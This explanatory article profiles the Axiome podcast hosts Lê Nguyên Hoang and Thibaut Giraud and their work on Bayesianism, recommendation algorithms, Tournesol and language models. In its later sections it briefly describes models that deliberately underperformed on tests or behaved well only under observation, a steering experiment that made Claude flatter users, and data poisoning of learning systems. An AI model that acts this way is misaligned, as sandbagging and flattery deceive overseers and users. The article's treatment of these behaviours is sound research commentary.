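# Lê Nguyên Hoang and Thibaut Giraud: the Axiome podcast and their shared work on philosophy and AI

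## The two hosts and how the podcast worked

Axiome is a French-language podcast on mathematics and philosophy. Its hosts are Lê Nguyên Hoang, a mathematician who runs the YouTube channel Science4All, and Thibaut Giraud, a philosopher who makes videos under the name Monsieur Phi. They started it in 2017 and have released 31 episodes, most of them before the end of 2020. Each has also written books and done research of his own, and both came to spend much of their time on artificial intelligence.

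### Hoang before Axiome

Hoang trained as an engineer at the École Polytechnique, near Paris, then completed a doctorate in applied mathematics in Montréal in 2014. His research was in game theory, on Bayesian games and mechanism design. In a Bayesian game, each player knows something the others don't and has to act on probabilities about what they know. Mechanism design means choosing the rules of a game so that players who look after their own interests still produce the outcome you want.

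In his professional profile, which DeepEnrich reproduces, Hoang describes four papers from those years. In the first, he reformulated Bayesian games using what he calls return functions instead of strategies, which let him compute approximate equilibria (situations in which no player gains by changing plans alone). He then applied the method to cake-cutting, the standard problem of dividing something among people who value its parts differently, and looked for rules that give people a reason to be honest about their preferences. The third paper was about putting different people's satisfaction on a common scale by having them compare what each received, and it led him to new definitions of fairness. In the fourth, he applied this work to scheduling shifts that respect employees' preferences.

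After a postdoctoral year at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Hoang joined EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, in August 2016. His job combined research and communication. He ran two YouTube channels for the school, Wandida for short lessons and ZettaBytes for interviews with researchers. AMLD, a machine-learning conference held at EPFL, listed him in 2020 simply as a science communicator.

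In *Lê Nguyên Hoang*, the biographical page on his site, Hoang recalls launching Science4All in April 2012, before any of these posts, as a platform where many researchers would write. Many friends promised him articles but few delivered, so he wrote a lot of it himself. He later added videos, at first as a sideline to the articles, on an English channel and a French one, which became the more popular. When Axiome began, he had been popularizing mathematics and physics for five years.

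### Giraud before Axiome

Giraud came from the technical end of philosophy. In 2014, as a doctoral student at the Institut Jean Nicod in Paris, he published *Sémantique formelle et engagement ontologique* ("Formal semantics and ontological commitment"). He worked on the two subjects in the title. A theory's ontological commitments are the things you have to count as real if you accept the theory. Formal semantics is the mathematical account of what makes the sentences of an artificial language true. Giraud thought formal semantics could serve as a guide to ontological commitments. In a paper in *Synthese* the same year (abstract on PhilArchive), he proposed working in the other direction, starting from a view about what exists and then building a semantics for your logic that commits you to exactly that. His test case was second-order logic, which makes general statements about properties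 as well as individual things, and so raises the question of whether properties exist.

Giraud's other subject was objects that don't exist. Meinongians, named after the Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong, hold that we can say true things about Sherlock Holmes or a round square even though neither exists. But a round square would be both round and not round. Modal Meinongians try to avoid such contradictions by saying that the object has its strange properties in some other world and not necessarily in ours. In *On modal Meinongianism*, Giraud showed that the philosopher Graham Priest's original version of the theory fails to do this, because some of the models it allows contain true contradictions in the actual world. Priest and Francesco Berto had noticed the problem and suggested a fix. Giraud argued that their fix was highly questionable and proposed a simpler version of the theory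 that avoids the problem.

Both hosts had already studied questions close to the other's field. Giraud, the philosopher, wrote his doctorate on logic, and Hoang, the mathematician, spent part of his on what makes a division fair.

### How both came to AI

Hoang seems to have turned to AI security at EPFL in Lausanne. Polytechnique Insights' *Lê Nguyên Hoang*, a short biography, describes him as working on it at both MIT and EPFL, but his own account of his year at MIT mentions only game theory, resource allocation and online optimisation. He said his aim at EPFL was to find mathematical guarantees that a system could learn people's deep preferences, and to encourage large technology companies to align their algorithms with the interests of all humanity.

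This is a version of the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people want it to pursue. One difficulty is that people want different things, and some will lie to get their way. Hoang's doctoral work is relevant here. He wanted systems that were "strategyproof", meaning nobody gains by misreporting what they want.

Much of the alignment literature is about superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. People can worry about how such a system would behave without believing that one exists. Both hosts discussed the idea early on their channels. Giraud gave a lecture on it, and Hoang made a video about "AI takeoff", the transition from AI below human level to superintelligence, which many people expect to be fast and hard to predict.

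Hoang also turned his attention to recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which videos or posts a platform shows to each user. These algorithms matter even without great intelligence because they make that choice for so many people at once. In 2021 he co-founded Tournesol, a project that asks volunteers to compare videos so that the best can be recommended. In MyPodcastData's list of chapters for his interview on *Le Futurologue*, another French podcast, one title contrasts "super AI" with recommendation AI, and another is a question about why anyone should concentrate on the latter. Since 2023 he has also run Calicarpa, a company that offers training and advice on the security of machine-learning systems.

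Giraud's best-known work on AI is about large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. The bookseller Le Grand Jeu's notice for his 2025 book, *La parole aux machines*, describes them in the usual way, as artificial neural networks that have learned to predict words and, in doing so, to converse and argue. Giraud is trained in philosophy, and Anselin (2026), in *Robots parleurs*, reviewed the book as a contribution to the philosophical question of whether this amounts to using language. Anselin introduces him as someone the general public knows by his YouTube pseudonym.

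### Format and funding

The hosts describe Axiome as a podcast "à l'interface entre les maths et la philo" (at the interface between maths and philosophy) on Rephonic's directory page *Axiome* (June 2026). They publish each conversation on the podcast's own YouTube channel and through an audio feed for podcast apps.

The podcast's production is plain. In the more recent episodes, the two hosts catch up on what they have been doing and then discuss a handful of videos by other people, with links in the notes. One early listener, who reviewed the podcast in about 2018, recommended only adding an opening theme.

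The hosts raise money through donations on Tipeee, a French site where viewers can support creators. In Axiome's description, they link to their individual Tipeee pages, with none for the podcast itself, and ask listeners to help them continue "nos vidéos et notre podcast" (our videos and our podcast). A donor therefore picks a host and supports everything that host makes, so this arrangement doesn't show what Axiome earned or cost. Both hosts depended on Tipeee, and they opened one of the later episodes by discussing problems at the site.

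### When it ran

The starting date is fairly secure. Hoang gives 2017 in his profile, and Rephonic's "9 years ago", counted back from June 2026, agrees.

It is harder to tell when the podcast ended, because Rephonic shows the latest episodes without dates. In the fourth most recent, the hosts look back on lockdown and on how they had used social media over the preceding months, which suggests it dates from 2020. If the directory's count is complete, 27 episodes came before it, or one every five to seven weeks. Only three have come since. In the second most recent, the hosts discuss a New York Times video on liberal hypocrisy from November 2021. In the newest, which must be later still, Giraud interviews Hoang and a co-author about their science-fiction story.

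The last known episode dates from between the end of 2021 and June 2026. Rephonic labels the podcast "monthly", but nine years of monthly episodes would come to more than a hundred. Hoang's profile still lists him as running Axiome, but that entry mentions nothing later than 2020, so it is weak evidence that the podcast is still active. Most likely, Axiome came out regularly for about three years and occasionally after that, and is now dormant.

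### Joint episodes, appearances and links

It helps to distinguish three ways Hoang and Giraud worked together. People who follow both channels tend to think of them as a pair, and it is easy to credit both with things only one of them said.

The joint episodes, which Hoang and Giraud both hosted for Axiome, are the best evidence of where they agreed or differed, because both are present and either can object. Their roles can still be unequal, as in the science-fiction interview, where Giraud asks the questions and Hoang is the guest. That episode is mostly a source for Hoang's ideas.

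When one of them appears in a video on the other's channel, the channel's owner normally chooses the subject and does the editing. The appearance therefore shows little more than the guest's willingness to contribute, and it doesn't make him a co-author of the argument.

Links are even weaker evidence that the two hosts agree. When Hoang lists one of Giraud's videos under his own, he is recommending it to viewers, but he may disagree with much of it.

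Hoang's description of his video on AI takeoff mentions Giraud twice, which could be mistaken for a sign that Giraud appeared in it, but nothing in the description suggests that he took part. The text is preserved in the BetaSeries catalogue entry *De l'IA à la superintelligence* and must date from December 2017 or later because it cites a research paper released that month. Near the top, Hoang links to Axiome's YouTube channel and audio feed under the words "Moi en podcast avec Mr Phi" ("me in a podcast with Mr Phi"). Further down, he lists Giraud's lecture on superintelligence.

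Hoang put the lecture in a long reading list that also includes a talk by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his book *Superintelligence*, several explainers from English-language channels, and a video on peak oil by the French YouTuber Le Réveilleur. In one of the last Axiome episodes, the hosts discuss another Le Réveilleur video, on the UN's climate panel. Hoang often recommended other people's work, and Giraud was one of a number of French video-makers who benefited. Unlike the others, Giraud shared a podcast with Hoang, who advertised it above everything else on the list.

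## What the episodes and shared videos discuss

Rephonic reproduces the opening lines of the hosts' notes for the latest four of Axiome's 31 episodes. These lines are mostly lists of subjects and links, so they show what Hoang and Giraud discussed but not what they concluded.

### Lockdown, life and crime

In the oldest of the four, probably from 2020, the hosts discussed the Covid lockdown and their use of social networks in the preceding months, then turned to "la Lyfe", a broad definition of life. Stuart Bartlett and Michael Wong proposed the term in 2020 for any system that does four things: it draws on a source of energy, makes more of itself, keeps its internal conditions stable and learns from its surroundings. Life on Earth is then one kind of lyfe, and others might exist with a completely different chemistry. The subject suits a podcast hosted by a mathematician and a philosopher,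 because scientists can test whether something meets the four conditions but not whether these are the right conditions.

The hosts also discussed the contagion of crime, the idea that crime spreads between people who know each other. It's hard to show that this happens. When several friends commit crimes, one may have influenced the others, but they may also have become friends because they were already alike, or they may all live in a neighbourhood with no jobs. The episode notes also mention statistical oddities in a set of results.

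### Other people's videos

The next two episodes are mostly reviews of videos from other channels. One of these, from the critical-thinking channel Hygiène Mentale, is about bias and noise. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy is biased, and one that gives a different reading each time you step on it is noisy. The average squared error equals the square of the bias plus the variance, which measures the noise. You can find out how noisy a group of judges or doctors is by giving them all the same case, even if you don't know the right answer, but you need the right answer to find their bias.

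In the same episode, Hoang and Giraud discussed Le Réveilleur's guide to the UN climate panel's reports, and a video on intellectual property by the YouTuber Philoxime.

They opened the following episode with the trouble at Tipeee and then turned to four videos. One, by Chat Sceptique, is about telling science from pseudoscience, which its title describes as "pas gagné" (far from easy). Karl Popper's well-known answer to this question, which philosophers call the demarcation problem, was that an observation must be able to prove a scientific theory wrong. But astrologers sometimes make predictions that turn out false, which would make astrology scientific by this test, and good scientists don't drop a successful theory the first time a result conflicts with it. Another of the four is the New York Times video on liberal hypocrisy, which accuses Democratic-run American states of betraying their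 own values on housing, taxes and schools.

Much of this material is about how to judge evidence. The discussions of crime contagion, statistical oddities, bias and noise, the climate reports and pseudoscience all deal with when to believe a claim that comes with data or a scientific label, and none of them is about AI.

### SmartPoop

The exception is the newest episode, in which Giraud interviews Hoang and Tristan, from the channel Risque Alpha, about their science-fiction novel SmartPoop. Hoang announced the novel in *SmartPoop 1.0*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss rationality and the dangers of AI. In the post, he describes his co-author, presumably Tristan, as a friend and medical doctor. They gave the novel away online and sold it in print.

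The story follows a start-up, also called SmartPoop, which sells automated analysis of people's stools. The product allows highly personalised medical diagnosis, but in each chapter its deployment has unwanted side effects, usually with tragic medical and social consequences. The main characters are the company's founders, who have to take responsibility for their technology, live with its effects, and find ways to make it more secure and ethical.

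Hoang wanted the book to be easy and fun to read, and says a friend described it as "scato-pedagogical". But he had a serious aim. He hoped to make readers aware of the danger of algorithms and of how hard it is to make them "robustly beneficial", which roughly means that they keep doing good when conditions change or people misuse them. He says the book illustrates his concerns about very powerful algorithmic systems, "from governance to alignment". Governance here means who decides what a company may deploy and who answers for the harm.

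In SmartPoop, at least as Hoang summarizes it, the start-up's software has one narrow job, and the harm comes from using it among real people. The story's points about AI don't depend on superintelligence, so it's a good introduction for someone who finds that idea far-fetched. It's a less good guide to the worst cases that people in AI safety worry about, because SmartPoop's founders can improve the product after each disaster, while a sufficiently powerful system might not leave anyone the chance to fix it.

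### How much of Axiome is about AI

One of the four documented episodes is mainly about AI, which is one of the eleven subjects listed in the hosts' notes. The conversation about social networks might also have touched on recommendation algorithms. Posting as len hoang lnh on the Effective Altruism Forum during the pandemic, Hoang argued that anyone worried about artificial general intelligence should worry about those algorithms too.

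Neither fraction is a good estimate for the whole podcast. The four episodes are the latest ones, from a period when the hosts had slowed down and were often reviewing other people's videos. They probably recorded most of the other 27 between 2017 and 2020, when Hoang also made a long series on AI, so the share could easily have been higher then. At least one of the 31 episodes is about AI, but the exact number is unknown. Rephonic's category labels don't help, since it files Axiome under medicine and under health and fitness as well as science. It advertises full transcripts to subscribers, and a keyword search of those would give a much better count.

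Hoang had other places to talk about AI, which is some reason to expect that little of Axiome was about it. His AI series on Science4All ran to at least 26 episodes. On his biographical page, he also lists Robustly Beneficial, a podcast on AI safety, among the channels he manages, and he doesn't mention Axiome. This is weak evidence that Axiome was a general conversation in which AI came up from time to time.

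### The video on takeoff

Hoang advertised Axiome and recommended Giraud's lecture in the description of his video on AI takeoff, episode 25 of his AI series. That description, preserved on BetaSeries, is the clearest link between Axiome and the dangers of AI, although it isn't part of the podcast.

Hoang calls takeoff "une sorte de bombe à retardement" (a kind of time bomb). The image combines two worries, that takeoff would be fast and that people wouldn't know when it would happen. Either could be true without the other, since everyone might see a fast takeoff coming, and a slow one might begin before anyone noticed.

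It's less clear how far Hoang himself believed this. He attributes the expectation of a fast takeoff to "beaucoup" (many people), and he uses the conditional, which French writers often use to report a claim without vouching for it. But he took the danger seriously enough to make the next episode about five catastrophes an AI could cause.

The first video on Hoang's list of recommendations is Giraud's lecture, "Conférence sur la super-intelligence + suppléments" ("Lecture on superintelligence, plus extras"). Giraud had therefore spoken publicly about superintelligence by the time Hoang posted his description, probably in late 2017 or 2018. It is unclear from the title whether Giraud thought superintelligence was likely, or how dangerous he thought it would be.

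Most of the reading on Hoang's list is by people who think the danger is real, such as Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the video-maker Robert Miles. A few items lean the other way or concern possible limits, including an article in which the computer scientist Jean-Paul Delahaye denies that any machine has passed the Turing test and a talk by the physicist Julie Grollier on computers' "energy addiction".

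### The argument for a fast takeoff

The argument for a fast takeoff is older than either channel, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the best-known version. It goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems get better because people do research on them. They have ideas, write code, run experiments and interpret the results.
2. This is intellectual work, so a capable enough AI system could do some of it, and eventually most of it.
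3. When such a system improves AI, it also improves the researcher, since the next version will be better at research.
4. The next improvement therefore arrives sooner, and the one after that sooner still.
5. The time between a system that is plainly below us and one that is far above us may then be short, perhaps too short for anyone to react.

Bostrom writes the rate of improvement as a ratio, dI/dt = O/R, where I is the system's intelligence, O is the effort and skill that go into improving it, and R is the difficulty of making further progress, which he calls recalcitrance. As long as humans do all the research, O doesn't depend on I. Once the system does most of the research itself, O grows in proportion to I, and whether improvement speeds up depends on how R changes.

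If R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If progress gets harder at the same rate as the system gets smarter, the two effects cancel out and intelligence improves at a steady pace, with no takeoff. If progress gets easier as the system gets smarter, each doubling takes less time than the last. For example, if the first took twelve months, the second six and the third three, and the pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. This can't literally happen, but it means that growth would continue until it hit some limit that the equation doesn't include.

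Tim Urban's essay *The AI Revolution* (2015), also on Hoang's list, helps explain why there could be little warning. On a scale of intelligence that runs from insects to superintelligence, a slow-witted person and Einstein are almost in the same place, though we tend to see a huge gap between them. A steadily improving system might therefore look unimpressive for years and then pass through the whole human range in a short time. A warning one year ahead isn't much use to a government that needs three years to write and pass a law.

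Hoang's list also includes a machine that did something like this in a small world. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself. They gave it the rules of chess but no human games. It started with random moves, and after about four hours of training it was stronger than Stockfish, then one of the best chess programs.

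### What could slow the loop

The main objection is that research takes more than intelligence. AI researchers need computing power and time for experiments to finish, and they depend on other people in their organisations to approve budgets, build data centres and check that products are safe. A smarter system doesn't automatically get more of any of these.

AlphaZero illustrates this too. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate the practice games, so the "four hours" involved an enormous amount of computing. Chess also has the unusual advantage that a program can find out who won by playing the game out in software. An AI system trying to improve medicine or run a company would often have to wait for results from the real world. AI research is somewhere in between, because the experiments happen on computers but the big ones are slow and expensive.

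Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, with six spent on thinking and programming and four on waiting for experiments. If AI did the thinking and programming instantly, the project would still take four weeks. Research would be two and a half times as fast, and a smarter AI wouldn't speed it up further unless it also cut the waiting.

It might well do that. A better researcher picks more informative experiments and finds ways to get the same result with less computing power, so the four weeks wouldn't stay fixed. But even if they did, the objection would be much stronger against a takeoff in days than against a short warning time. At two and a half times the speed, ten years of progress takes four, which most governments would find hard to keep up with.

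### What AI researchers expected

Hoang also cited *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. In 2016 they asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. About a fifth of them, 352 people, replied. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this happening within 45 years, or by about 2061.

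That number is less reliable than it looks. Grace and colleagues asked some of the researchers a slightly different question, when machines would be able to take over every human occupation, and the combined forecast was over 120 years. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it's hard to see what work people would still do for another seventy-odd years. Most likely, the respondents had no settled view and the wording strongly affected their answers.

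The survey also covered takeoff. Grace and colleagues asked how likely AI was to be vastly better than humans at every task within two years of machines outperforming workers at all of them. The median answer was 10%. Hoang's claim that many people expected this is true of the writers on his reading list, but most researchers in the survey thought a fast takeoff unlikely.

The main forecast moved earlier in later surveys. When Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, the forecast date for a 50% chance was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in their 2022 survey.

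## What the hosts argue in their books and papers

Hoang and Giraud present their own views in separate books. Hoang published one on reasoning in general and another on AI a year later. Giraud's book is about language models throughout.

### Hoang on reasoning

In *La formule du savoir* ("The formula of knowledge"), Hoang (2018) defends Bayesianism, the view that beliefs are degrees of probability and that you should revise them by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. Philosophers call these degrees credences. For example, someone might be fairly confident of staying alive until their next talk, but less confident that the talk will go well (*Bayesian Epistemology*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In his subtitle, Hoang promises a unified philosophy of knowledge founded on Bayes' theorem.

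Bayes' rule is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

where H is a claim, E is a piece of evidence, P(H) is the probability you gave the claim beforehand, and P(H | E) is the probability you should give it once you have seen the evidence. It's easier to use with odds. You take the odds you started with and multiply them by the number of times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it's false.

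Suppose you give a claim a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9. You then find evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds become 4 to 9, so the probability is 4/13, or about 31%. The evidence supports the claim, but the claim is still more likely false than true. People often miss this because they look only at how well the evidence fits the claim.

A standard objection is that the rule doesn't set a starting probability. Someone who began at 50% would reach 80% on the same evidence, and the formula doesn't determine which of you is right. More evidence brings your estimates closer together. After five independent pieces of that strength, you would be at 99.1% and the other person at 99.9%. But someone who started at one in a million would reach only about 0.1%, and someone who started at zero would never move.

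Hoang's reply seems to be that starting beliefs are nothing to be ashamed of, since he called his fifth chapter "Gloire aux préjugés" (glory to prejudices). There is a good argument for this. If evidence multiplies your odds by four, you need some odds for it to multiply, so a person with no prior opinion could learn nothing.

Two chapters later, in "Le démon de Solomonoff", Hoang turns to the question of which prejudices to have. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s that simpler theories should start with higher probabilities, where a theory is simple if a short computer program can generate its predictions. Each extra bit in the program halves the theory's starting probability, so a theory that needs ten more bits than its rival starts 1,024 times less likely. Five pieces of evidence of the strength above would make the two equally likely.

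This makes the starting point less arbitrary but doesn't fully answer the objection. A program's length depends on the programming language, so somebody still has to choose one. Nobody can apply the method exactly either, because no procedure can find the shortest program in every case. The title of Hoang's later chapter, "Vite et (assez) bien" (fast and fairly well), suggests that he settles for approximations in practice. He does so in his software for Tournesol, where he and his colleagues picked the starting assumptions by hand.

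### Why Hoang starts with recommendation algorithms

Hoang wrote *Le Fabuleux Chantier* ("The fabulous endeavour", 2019) with El Mahdi El Mhamdi, another computer science researcher at EPFL. In an Effective Altruism Forum post asking for feedback on the manuscript, they listed three theses: making AI beneficial is urgent, it is a huge challenge, and so all sorts of talented people should get the best possible conditions to help. They described the third as the book's real goal.

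The third thesis also needs the premise that people can do much about the problem, which doesn't follow from the problem being urgent and enormous. Hoang supplied something like this premise in his 2020 talk *The fabulous endeavor*, where he promised a roadmap that would break the challenge into more tractable subproblems.

The case for urgency is based on algorithms people already use. According to EPFL's *In a new book, IC scientists draft a roadmap for beneficial AI*, the two researchers wanted to shift attention from future technology to the software that influences how people read the news or watch YouTube. In his talk, Hoang counted YouTube's recommender among the most powerful AIs of the day. He must have meant its influence, because it can't hold a conversation or write a program.

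Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) quantified that influence in *Tournesol*, reporting that in 2019, 70% of the billion hours people spent on YouTube each day came from recommendations. This figure overstates the algorithm's power over what people believe, because many viewers would have found the same video by searching or watched something very similar.

The other half of the argument is about goals. The main lesson of Waag's *Science4All*, a short guide to Hoang's channel, is that companies have chosen to optimise their recommendation algorithms for engagement over truth or well-being, and that the harms are predictable. An algorithm that maximises viewing time will recommend a misleading video on vaccines over a careful one if people watch the misleading one for longer. Hoang is also concerned about what he and his colleagues call "mute news", important information that nobody hides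 but that gets lost among everything else.

If engagement is the wrong goal, engineers need data on a better one. Hoang and colleagues argue that no suitable data existed. Their central claim is that "any algorithm trained on uncontrolled data must not be trusted", because someone can plant misleading examples to control what it learns. They conclude that no learning algorithm could yet be safe.

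That conclusion is too strong, because developers can test a system after training it and limit the damage it can do. Even Tournesol's designers have to accept data they only partly control, since it comes from strangers. But the weaker claim, that people can manipulate a system that learns from the public, is hard to dispute, and it explains most of Tournesol's design.

### Hoang's case in 2026

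Hoang restated the argument in *The addictive design of social media under fire from regulators*, after the European Commission issued a preliminary opinion in February 2026 that TikTok had failed to limit its app's addictive design. He calls recommendation AI a civilisational risk. His best evidence is an experiment on X, published in *Science* in November 2025, in which volunteers installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds. Some saw more posts hostile to the other political side, and others fewer. Within about a week, their feelings towards that side had changed as much as Americans' feelings usually change in three years.

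The experiment is good evidence that the order of posts matters, because the researchers changed only the order and compared similar groups. But the effect was about two points on a hundred-point scale, so Hoang's word "monumental" may overstate it.

Hoang misreports a 2014 study in which Adam Kramer and colleagues hid some emotional posts from Facebook users. He writes that this cut users' activity by about five standard deviations, a fall that would be obvious to anyone who looked at the site. The five is a test statistic, which shows how confident the researchers could be that there was any effect. The study covered almost 690,000 users, enough to detect tiny effects, and the effects it found were tiny. When the researchers hid positive posts, for example, the share of positive words in what users wrote fell by about a tenth of a percentage point.

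Hoang also objects to scientists who say that the harm "has not been proven" without adding that the companies keep the relevant data secret. He is right that missing evidence means less when one side controls the evidence. But by Bayes' rule, secrecy raises the probability of harm only to the extent that harmless companies would be more open, and companies also keep data secret to protect users' privacy or stay ahead of competitors. The leaked Facebook documents he cites are better evidence of harm than the secrecy is.

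His remedy is for Europe to invest in alternatives that meet democratic standards, and one of those he names is Tournesol, which he directs.

### How Tournesol turns comparisons into scores

A Tournesol volunteer picks two videos and moves a slider towards the one they think more people should see. Volunteers can also compare the videos on nine optional criteria, such as reliability and clarity. Hoang and his colleagues preferred comparisons to star ratings because people use stars differently. If very rigorous viewers rate a mathematics video and easy-going ones rate a cookery video, the mathematics video may look less reliable. But comparisons take more thought and may put some volunteers off. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026), a later paper that builds on the team's research, is about combining comparisons with ratings.

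Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2022), in *Solidago*, which they revised in September 2024, describe how the software gets from sliders to a public score.

1. **Trust.** Volunteers with an email address from an institution such as the World Health Organization start with a trust score of 1, the maximum. A Gmail address earns nothing, since anyone can create hundreds. Trusted users can vouch for others, but each vouch passes on only a little trust. If you have a score of 1 and vouch for one person, they get about 0.13. If you vouch for a thousand fake accounts, they get less than 0.8 between them.
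2. **Votes.** Users without much trust still get a small vote. On each video, the extra votes they receive can't exceed two plus a tenth of the trusted total. If ten fully trusted people and a hundred unknown accounts judge a video publicly, the unknown accounts have three votes between them.
3. **Personal scores.** The software finds the scores that best explain each volunteer's slider positions.
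4. **A common scale.** It then adjusts for people who spread their scores widely or narrowly, using up to a hundred of the most active users with enough trust as the reference.
5. **Combination.** It merges the personal scores into one score per video.
6. **Display.** It converts the result x to 100x/√(1 + x²), which always lies between −100 and 100.

The third step uses a version of the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians developed in 1952 to rank things from paired comparisons. If two videos' scores differ by d, Tournesol's version predicts an average slider position of coth(d) − 1/d, where 0 is the middle and 1 is the far end. The software chooses scores that fit the volunteer's answers, with a small penalty for scores far from zero.

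That penalty is a Bayesian prior, and it amounts to assuming that a video is ordinary until comparisons show otherwise. If you compare only two videos and move the slider halfway towards one, they get scores of about +0.85 and −0.85. If you move it all the way, they get +5 and −5. Without the prior, the second case would have no solution, because moving the scores further apart would always fit such an extreme judgment slightly better.

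The prior would also have given a score of zero to both an average video on Tournesol and an average video on YouTube, even though the Tournesol video is better, because volunteers mostly compare good videos. Hoang and colleagues fixed this by shifting the scale until about 15% of rated videos fell below zero, a figure they chose themselves. This is a small example of how a Bayesian starts with a reasonable guess, sees where it goes wrong and adjusts it.

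To combine people's scores, the designers aimed for a level that about four-fifths of the voting weight would meet or exceed, rather than the average. As a result, a video that everyone finds fairly good scores higher than one that half the voters love and the other half detest. They also pulled every score towards zero, so at this step one full vote can move a video by at most about ten points. The hundred unknown accounts in the example could move it by thirty at most. This is real protection, though thirty points would still matter to a video near the top of the list.

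By September 2024, over 10,000 active users had made more than 190,000 comparisons of over 35,000 videos. On average, each user made about 19 comparisons and each video appeared in about 11. Hoang and colleagues also tested the software on simulated users, some of whom always voted against the honest consensus. Stricter limits on each person's influence helped when there were many such users, but made the scores less accurate when most people were honest. Real attackers would probably be subtler. They could vote honestly on most videos to gain trust and lie about the few they cared about.

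Even with no attackers, the scores show what Tournesol's volunteers would recommend, and the volunteers aren't a random sample of the public. A platform that adopted the scores would replace its own choice of goal with theirs. This might well be an improvement, but justifying it would require a separate argument about who should decide.

One of the software's guarantees, which mathematicians call monotonicity, led Hoang to language models. If you change your comparisons in a video's favour, your score for it can't fall. Developers also train chatbots on comparisons, by asking people which of two answers is better, but there the guarantee can fail. Training a model to prefer answer A to answer B can make A less likely, as long as B becomes even less likely. The model then produces a third answer that wasn't in the comparison. Bareilles, Fageot, Hoang and colleagues (2025) studied monotonicity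 in language model training in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*.

### Giraud on machines that speak

Giraud opens *La parole aux machines* (2025) by claiming that "nous avons perdu le monopole du langage" (we have lost the monopoly on language). In a May 2026 review in *La Vie des idées*, Anselin presents the book as an investigation of how language models work, whether they understand what they say, and whether people can align them with human values.

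Giraud stresses that nobody programs a language model's abilities directly. In older AI, engineers wrote their solution as rules, so they could explain every step. A language model adjusts billions of numbers as it learns to predict text, and its makers can't tell from those numbers what it will be able to do, so they find out by trying prompts. One successful prompt can prove that a model has an ability, but a hundred failures don't prove that it lacks one, because the next prompt might work. This makes it hard to justify confident claims about what these systems will never do.

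Critics have called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they use probabilities to string together bits of text they have seen. Giraud accepts that the models use probabilities, but he argues that the metaphor leaves out the most important thing, that they build internal representations of what their text is about.

In his chess example, researchers trained a model only on written records of games, which list the moves but don't show the board. They found artificial neurons whose activity depended on whether a particular piece stood on a particular square. This could have been a coincidence with no effect on the model's choices, so the researchers changed those neurons' activity as if the piece had been removed. The model then chose moves that made sense without the piece. It was evidently using something like a picture of the board.

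Anthropic's researchers did something similar with Claude, a general-purpose language model. Turning up one pattern of activity made Claude mention the Golden Gate Bridge constantly, and turning up another made it flatter the user.

The chess result is strong evidence against the simplest version of the parrot theory, but weaker evidence about understanding in general. A list of chess moves determines where every piece is, whereas text about grief or the taste of coffee describes its subject much less completely. The Claude experiments extend the evidence to ordinary language, but a pattern linked to a bridge might represent a good deal about the bridge or only the contexts in which people mention it.

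Giraud relies on functionalism to argue from representations to understanding. This theory defines a mental state by what causes it and how it affects other states and behaviour. If it is right, a computer with the same organisation as a brain could in principle have the same beliefs.

The best-known objection is John Searle's Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room and answers Chinese messages by following a rule book. People outside think that someone in the room understands Chinese, but the man doesn't. Searle concluded that running the right program isn't enough for understanding. Giraud replies that the man is only one component, and that the understanding, if there is any, belongs to the whole system of man and rule book. Searle's own answer to this argument was that the man could memorise the book and do everything in his head, and he still wouldn't understand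 Chinese. Whether you find this convincing depends largely on whether you already accept functionalism, so the thought experiment is unlikely to settle the question.

### Anselin's objections

Anselin thinks the book succeeds as teaching but doubts several of its conclusions. His most specific objection is about autonomy. Giraud distinguishes autonomy of means (planning how to reach a goal), of ends (choosing the goal) and of values (changing one's principles), and he discusses models that deliberately did badly on tests or behaved well only under observation. Yet Giraud also says that language models are simulators, not agents. Anselin asks how something with no intentions of its own can have autonomy of values. Anselin would rather say that a complex statistical system gives unpredictable results when conditions change.

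The tension is real, but Anselin's description also has a problem. When a model does badly on precisely the tests where a good score would have unwelcome consequences, you can predict its behaviour quite well by treating it as if it had a goal, so "unpredictable" doesn't fully describe it. His point that models can't act on their own is also dated, since companies now run them as agents that carry out long tasks. None of this shows that a model has intentions in the sense that people do, and Anselin grants that the danger may be the same either way.

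He also regrets that Giraud doesn't discuss the philosopher Michel Bitbol, who ties thinking to having a living body. And he thinks the opening claim depends on what speaking is. Humans have lost their monopoly if speaking means producing coherent text in a conversation, but the answer is less clear if it also takes an intention, lived experience and a place in social life. This seems right, and Giraud's claim is still striking under the first definition, because machines couldn't produce such text until a few years ago.

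### Where the two hosts differ

Hoang gives priority to recommendation algorithms, while Giraud concentrates on language models, including the possibility that they deceive people. One reason Hoang gives is that the advertising business behind recommendation is ten times the size of the chatbot market. By his figures, Meta's revenue in 2025 was about seventeen times what OpenAI expected. The difference shows how strong the incentive to capture users is, but not which technology is more dangerous, because a new one can be risky long before it earns much.

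The difference is mostly one of priority. Avis d'experts' broadcast note *How to make artificial intelligence work for you* (2020) describes Hoang and El Mhamdi as treating superintelligence as a major issue too. According to MyPodcastData's chapter list for a later interview, Hoang took questions on when AI would reach human level and whether to pause its development.

Hoang and Giraud disagree less about machine understanding than they seem to. In their 2021 paper, Hoang and his colleagues used the phrase "stochastic parrots" for systems that repeat the discrimination in their training data. Giraud rejects that metaphor as inadequate. Hoang's point holds even if Giraud is right, because a model could have a rich internal picture of the world and still have learned it from poisoned data. Hoang's argument doesn't depend on whether machines understand anything, which is one of the main questions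 for Giraud.

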